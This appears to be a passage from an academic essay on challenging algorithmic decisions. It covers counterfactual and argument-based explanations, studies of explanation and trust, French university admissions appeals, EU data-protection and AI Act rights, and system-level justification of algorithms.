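When a fact is wrong, the counterfactual helps her as much as the argument does. The argument is more useful when the facts are right but the reasoning is weak, because she can dispute the reasoning. However, her objection can change the penalty only if the penalty depends on the stated reason. If someone at the hospital wrote the reason afterwards, she could refute it and the model would still deduct 24 points.

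No counterfactual about her age alone would help her, because a younger patient in her circumstances would also have been refused. A record that included an argument for the age penalty would give her grounds to ask for a review of that penalty, but she would still be refused if it were removed.

Huang and Grote give other cases in which the useful counterfactual is hard to find. In one, Kenji would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The extra year is the smaller change by the employer's measure, so he may be told only about that. They argue that he should still be able to rely on the counterfactual about race. Sometimes only a combination of features matters, as when an applicant would have succeeded as a white man but not as a white woman or a man of another race. The number of combinations to check grows quickly, from seven for three suspect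 features to 1,023 for ten.

Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the mistake if it mentioned that ratio, but not if it mentioned only her savings. Huang and Grote propose showing applicants the facts on file and asking whether they are correct. An argument-based record that listed its inputs would make this easy.

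They also suggest letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker. The limit protects privacy, because someone with unlimited questions could reconstruct the model or infer facts about other people. Yaojun, a vegan, might need the case worker's help. A model predicts that he is at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't fit him. To challenge the prediction, he would need to know how these facts are connected, and a recorded argument about iron would explain part of the connection.

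Showing that a decision breaks the decision-maker's own principles helps to get it overturned. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) points out that most disputes over algorithmic decisions will end in negotiation, not in court, and therefore bases challenges on commitments the decision-maker already has. For example, a university that punishes only students who cheat should clear a student who can show that she didn't. This approach gives a student little leverage if the university's principles are themselves the problem.

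### Measured understanding and reported trust

In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could work out a robot's ethical principles from short explanations. Their software checks plans against one of three principles. The deontological principle forbids inherently bad actions, the utilitarian one requires one of the best reachable outcomes, and the do-no-harm principle forbids causing a bad outcome.

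The software then finds the facts behind the verdict. Suppose a plan includes a lie and a theft, both inherently bad. Either is enough to forbid the plan, so the software could truthfully cite only the lie. But someone who removed the lie would find the plan still forbidden. The software can therefore also list everything that must be removed before the plan is allowed, in this case both the lie and the theft. People who want to change the verdict need that full list, though one reason is enough if they only want to understand it.

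Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, excluding anyone who took less than three minutes or more than thirty. Participants read a version of the trolley problem in which a man could pull a lever to divert the trolley, then saw the robot's verdict with one of six explanations. The explanations were based on the three principles, with or without a comparison to the alternative action. Participants then predicted the robot's verdict on a new case, in which the man could stop the trolley only by pushing someone off a bridge.

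The most informative comparison is between two groups that saw the same verdict, that the man may pull the lever. One group read the deontological reason that pulling a lever is not inherently bad, and the other read that saving five lives is better than saving one. The first group thought the robot much less likely to approve of pushing (p < 0.0001), so they had learned something from the reason that they couldn't have learned from the verdict. Adding the alternative action to an explanation made no significant difference.

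This is good evidence of understanding because the participants had to apply the reason to a new case. But every group received an explanation, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations helped compared with the verdict alone. Readers of the deontological reason also had to work out that the robot would classify pushing a man off a bridge as inherently bad. This is easy, but it would be harder to work out how the robot would classify a disputed medical treatment. The participants also had nothing at stake, so we can't tell how well the explanations would work for someone whose father was in the robot's care.

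Other studies ask people how well they think they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants looked at charts that explained an AI system's decisions, with or without text written by a language model. With the text, ratings of perceived understanding rose by 0.35 and ratings of trust by 0.26. The gain in perceived understanding statistically accounted for at least part of the gain in trust. Participants felt better informed, but they may not have been able to judge the decisions any better. Even empty explanations can earn people's trust, as in the study that Hatherley and colleagues cite.

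Two experiments from 2026 measured more than ratings. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured how accurately people judged an AI's solutions to problems and how often they trusted wrong ones. People who couldn't solve a problem themselves judged the solution much more accurately when it came with an explanation. Those who already knew the answer were most accurate when they saw only the solution. If this carries over to medical decisions, a patient may gain more from an explanation than the doctor does.

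*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) randomly assigned participants to see no explanation, feature importance scores, single counterfactuals, or counterfactuals that gave a range of values. Only the ranges significantly improved both how well participants understood the model and how much they trusted it, as shown by their choices. A range could help someone planning a new application, but the hospital's patient would still not learn why her missed appointment counted.

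### What refused applicants ask for

Applicants refused by French universities file about 23,000 formal appeals a year with the regional education authorities. A single department may receive another 500 to 1,000 complaints and requests for reasons. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) used published research, surveys and official reports to examine why the answers so often disappoint people.

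The national platform, Parcoursup, matches school-leavers with courses using the Gale-Shapley algorithm. Each department applies its own academic criteria to its applicants, some by hand and some with local software. The education ministry can therefore explain the matching accurately and show that it is legal without telling a student why a department turned her down. Many students and parents believe that a good student deserves a place on the course of her choice, and the ministry's legal defence doesn't address that belief.

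Tajouri and colleagues distinguish four ways to explain or justify a decision: by technical correctness, by compliance with norms, by the values the designers expressed, and by an exchange of arguments. They consider the exchange of arguments the most promising for admissions, because applicants want to talk to the people in charge and make their case. But if each personal reply took 15 minutes, answering 1,000 requests would take one department 250 hours.

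Some of the stated reasons also conceal the real ones. A master's programme rejected a student who wanted to become a notary, although she had a respectable record and had completed internships in the profession. On the platform for master's degrees, refused applicants can find that their level was "satisfactory" while successful applicants' level was "excellent". According to the director of one law programme, selection actually depends on grades, although the regulations prohibit this. An honest argument-based record would have given applicants strong grounds for an appeal, so a department that selects by grades has a motive not to keep one.

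The case study shows that the existing replies don't answer the applicants' questions. Nobody compared applicants who had a conversation with applicants who received a standard letter, so we don't know whether dialogue would make refusals more acceptable. In a 2019 survey, 27% of students found the platform unfair, but some of them may have wanted one of the limited places, and no justification could have given them one.

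Specialists in AI regulation also doubt that a description of how a system works is enough. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 of them from European universities and public institutions for *Two Means to an End Goal*. The experts sorted 40 cards with ways to explain or challenge decisions, and discussed a fictional case in which a real French algorithm had flagged a welfare recipient for possible fraud. One said that a descriptive explanation doesn't establish that a decision is "correct, accurate, and legit". For that, people need normative information about the system's purpose and the values behind it.

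The experts thought that an individual complaint could correct one decision, but that people would usually have to act together to change a policy. They also worried that agencies offering proper explanations would be flooded with complaints. These are informed opinions, but Schmude and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks and interviewed nobody specifically as a welfare recipient. The study therefore shows what specialists think affected people need, and those people might care most about getting a quick reply or talking to a person.

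### Recomputing the decision after a challenge

If the record is a weighted argument graph, a person can challenge the decision by changing the graph and recalculating. In the earlier example, the possible harm supported notifying the overseer with a strength of 0.6. The patient's right to refuse counted against it, but his apparent confusion (0.5) had reduced the strength of that right from 0.8 to 0.4. As a result, the strength of notifying the overseer rose from 0.5 to 0.6, which was enough for the system to recommend it.

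Suppose the patient adds an objection: the monitor gave the same reading yesterday, when a nurse found him lucid. If this attacks the claim of confusion with a strength of 0.7, the calculation becomes:

1. Confusion falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.15.
2. The right to refuse keeps a strength of 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.68.
3. Notifying the overseer falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.6) = 0.46.

The system no longer recommends the call.

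The patient could instead accept all the arguments and dispute how much one of them matters. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) gives each link between arguments a weight from 0 to 1, which multiplies the strength passing along it. So far, every link has had a weight of 1. If he persuades the care home that one missed dose matters little, the home might give the link from harm to notifying a weight of 0.5. The support then drops to 0.3, and notifying ends with a strength of 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.45.

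Yin and colleagues define the *contestability problem* as finding link weights that give a conclusion a desired strength. Their program first measures how sensitive the conclusion is to each link r:

∇ᵣ = lim_{ε→0} [σ(w(r) + ε) − σ(w(r))] / ε

Here σ is the strength of the conclusion as a function of the weight w(r), with the other weights fixed. In the original graph, the sensitivity is 0.3 for the link from harm to notifying, 0.2 for the link from confusion to the right to refuse, and −0.2 for the link from that right to notifying. Reducing the weight of the link from harm by 0.1 therefore lowers the strength of the conclusion by 0.03. The program adjusts all the weights in small steps until the strength is within 0.01 of the target.

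The program reached the target on every randomly generated graph in the first experiment, in under 1.5 seconds on average. Yin and colleagues had proved that these targets were attainable, and nobody in the experiment had a real grievance. In the medicine example, changing the link weights can produce any result from 0.1 to 0.8. The program would find weights for a patient who wanted 0.2 as readily as for a manufacturer who wanted 0.75. It can identify what each of them would have to argue for, but they would still need to come up with the arguments.

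Someone with a formal right to challenge a decision may be unable to win if they can change only certain arguments. Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, search for changes to the arguments' starting strengths that would, for instance, put accepting a credit application above rejecting it. They prefer small changes and allow them only to arguments listed as *mutable*. In the care home example, lowering harm from 0.6 to 0.4 would prevent the call to the overseer. But suppose the care home lets the patient change only the strength of his right to refuse. Even if he raises it to 1, his apparent confusion halves it to 0.5, and notifying still ends at 0.55, so he cannot prevent the call.

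### Who may change the graph, and who must answer?

In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), a language model proposes arguments, a formal solver works out which are acceptable, and people can revise the arguments. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, want to let doctors add evidence or change weights in a graph that compares possible treatments. Both proposals would let people influence the result, but someone still has to decide whose changes count.

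Suppose the care home answers the patient's objection by arguing that a technician repaired the monitor overnight, and gives this argument a strength of 1. The objection's strength falls to 0, and the strength of notifying returns to 0.6. If the care home can always reply last and choose the strength of its own arguments, it will always win. The patient needs a chance to ask for the repair record, and someone independent of the care home should judge what the repair proves.

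It may also make sense to limit what the patient can change, because a change that suits one patient could harm another. Dejl and colleagues call a system *globally contestable* if a challenge to one decision can change the mechanism and improve later decisions about other people. This would spare later patients from having to make the same challenge, but it could also put some of them at risk. With the original weights, the system calls the overseer when confusion is above 0.25. If the care home reduced the link from harm to 0.5 for everyone, the system would call only when confusion was above 0.625. Patients between those levels would lose a call that some of them might need.

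A sensible division would let the patient, or someone acting for him, dispute facts and add objections about his own case. Changes to shared weights would need a wider review that included other patients and their families. The care home could answer for the facts and for any exceptions it refused to make, and the manufacturer for the weights it supplied. In practice the division may be less clear. The experts Schmude and colleagues interviewed repeatedly discussed how lawmakers, standards bodies, data protection authorities and developers should share responsibility. A patient shouldn't have to work out who is responsible before he can complain, so the care home should at least have to accept his complaint and pass it on.

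### Rights to reasons in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 25 May 2018, covers decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Articles 13 to 15 require organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic behind these decisions and their likely consequences. Where Article 22 allows such decisions, people can generally demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

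In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified what counts as meaningful information in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that such a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It also suggested that an organisation might meet this duty by explaining how far different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation may therefore satisfy the law even when it gives the person no grounds to challenge the decision.

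Tajouri and colleagues note that the GDPR does not explicitly require anyone to justify a decision, and that few systems are fully automated. If a nurse considered the model's score and made the final decision herself, the woman refused home nursing might not be able to rely on Article 22.

Article 86 of the AI Act could help her, because it also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a high-risk system's output. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A system used to assess eligibility for a public home-nursing programme would probably count as high-risk, since the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing eligibility for public healthcare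 services. But Article 86 doesn't give her a right to have the decision reversed, and it doesn't require the hospital to keep a record that she could rerun.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Whether the article has force before those duties start is open to dispute, because it belongs to a different chapter but protects only people affected by high-risk systems. A refused patient can safely count on it only from 2 December 2027.

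### Burdens that individual explanations leave out

Suppose that 400 applicants to the home-nursing programme are under 80 and have between 50 and 73 points for need. Of these, 100 live alone and 300 live with family. In each group, 30% have missed an appointment, which is 30 of those who live alone and 90 of those who live with family. The model refuses all 30 and accepts all 90. Each of the 30 could receive a letter saying, truthfully, that she would have got a place if she had missed no appointments. She would not learn from it that 90 applicants who live with family had also missed appointments and still got places.

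Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that individual explanations leave this kind of pattern unexamined and present the refusal as something the applicant should fix. In child protection, where local authorities already use algorithms to assess risk, parents might learn from a counterfactual that they need to move house or get mental health treatment to keep their child. This would give them a way to influence the outcome, but it would also give the state power over how they live.

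Pamuk wants officials to give a *system-level justification* instead. They would defend the system's goal, how developers trained it, and its effects on different groups, in terms the public can understand and dispute. For the nursing programme, the hospital would have to defend putting the whole burden of missed appointments on people who live alone.

The main example is the algorithm that assigned A-level grades in the United Kingdom after the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic. It relied partly on each school's past results. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered the biggest reductions. A counterfactual explanation would have shown those students how better school grades or a higher ranking could help, although the problem was in the algorithm's design. Officials explained that they wanted to limit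 grade inflation and preserve past averages, which allowed the public to connect that goal to the pattern of results. Protests followed and two senior officials resigned, although the algorithm had broken no law, according to Pamuk.

The example shows persuasively what individual explanations miss, but official justifications may achieve less than it suggests. A whole year group received its grades at the same time, so students could compare results even without the government's help. People who are refused home nursing get their letters one at a time and may never meet each other. Pamuk also accepts that system-level justifications work only if the public pays attention and can impose consequences.

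Publishing technical information doesn't guarantee that either. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has been unusually open about a tool that helps its staff decide which reports of child mistreatment to investigate. Researchers have studied the tool closely and still disagree about whether it is biased. Pamuk objects that county officials have not publicly defended the trade-offs to the families most affected.

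Argument-based records could provide some of the evidence for a system-level justification. If the hospital stored every decision in the same format, an auditor could count how often the argument about missed appointments led to a refusal and compare the 30 applicants with the 90. The auditor would also need the records of successful applicants, which a refused patient has no general right to see.

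Individual appeals can also make the pattern harder to find. If six of the 30 have relatives who help them appeal, and the hospital makes an exception for each, the most persistent complainants will be satisfied. The other 24 will still have no nurse, and the same rule will apply to the next applicant who lives alone.
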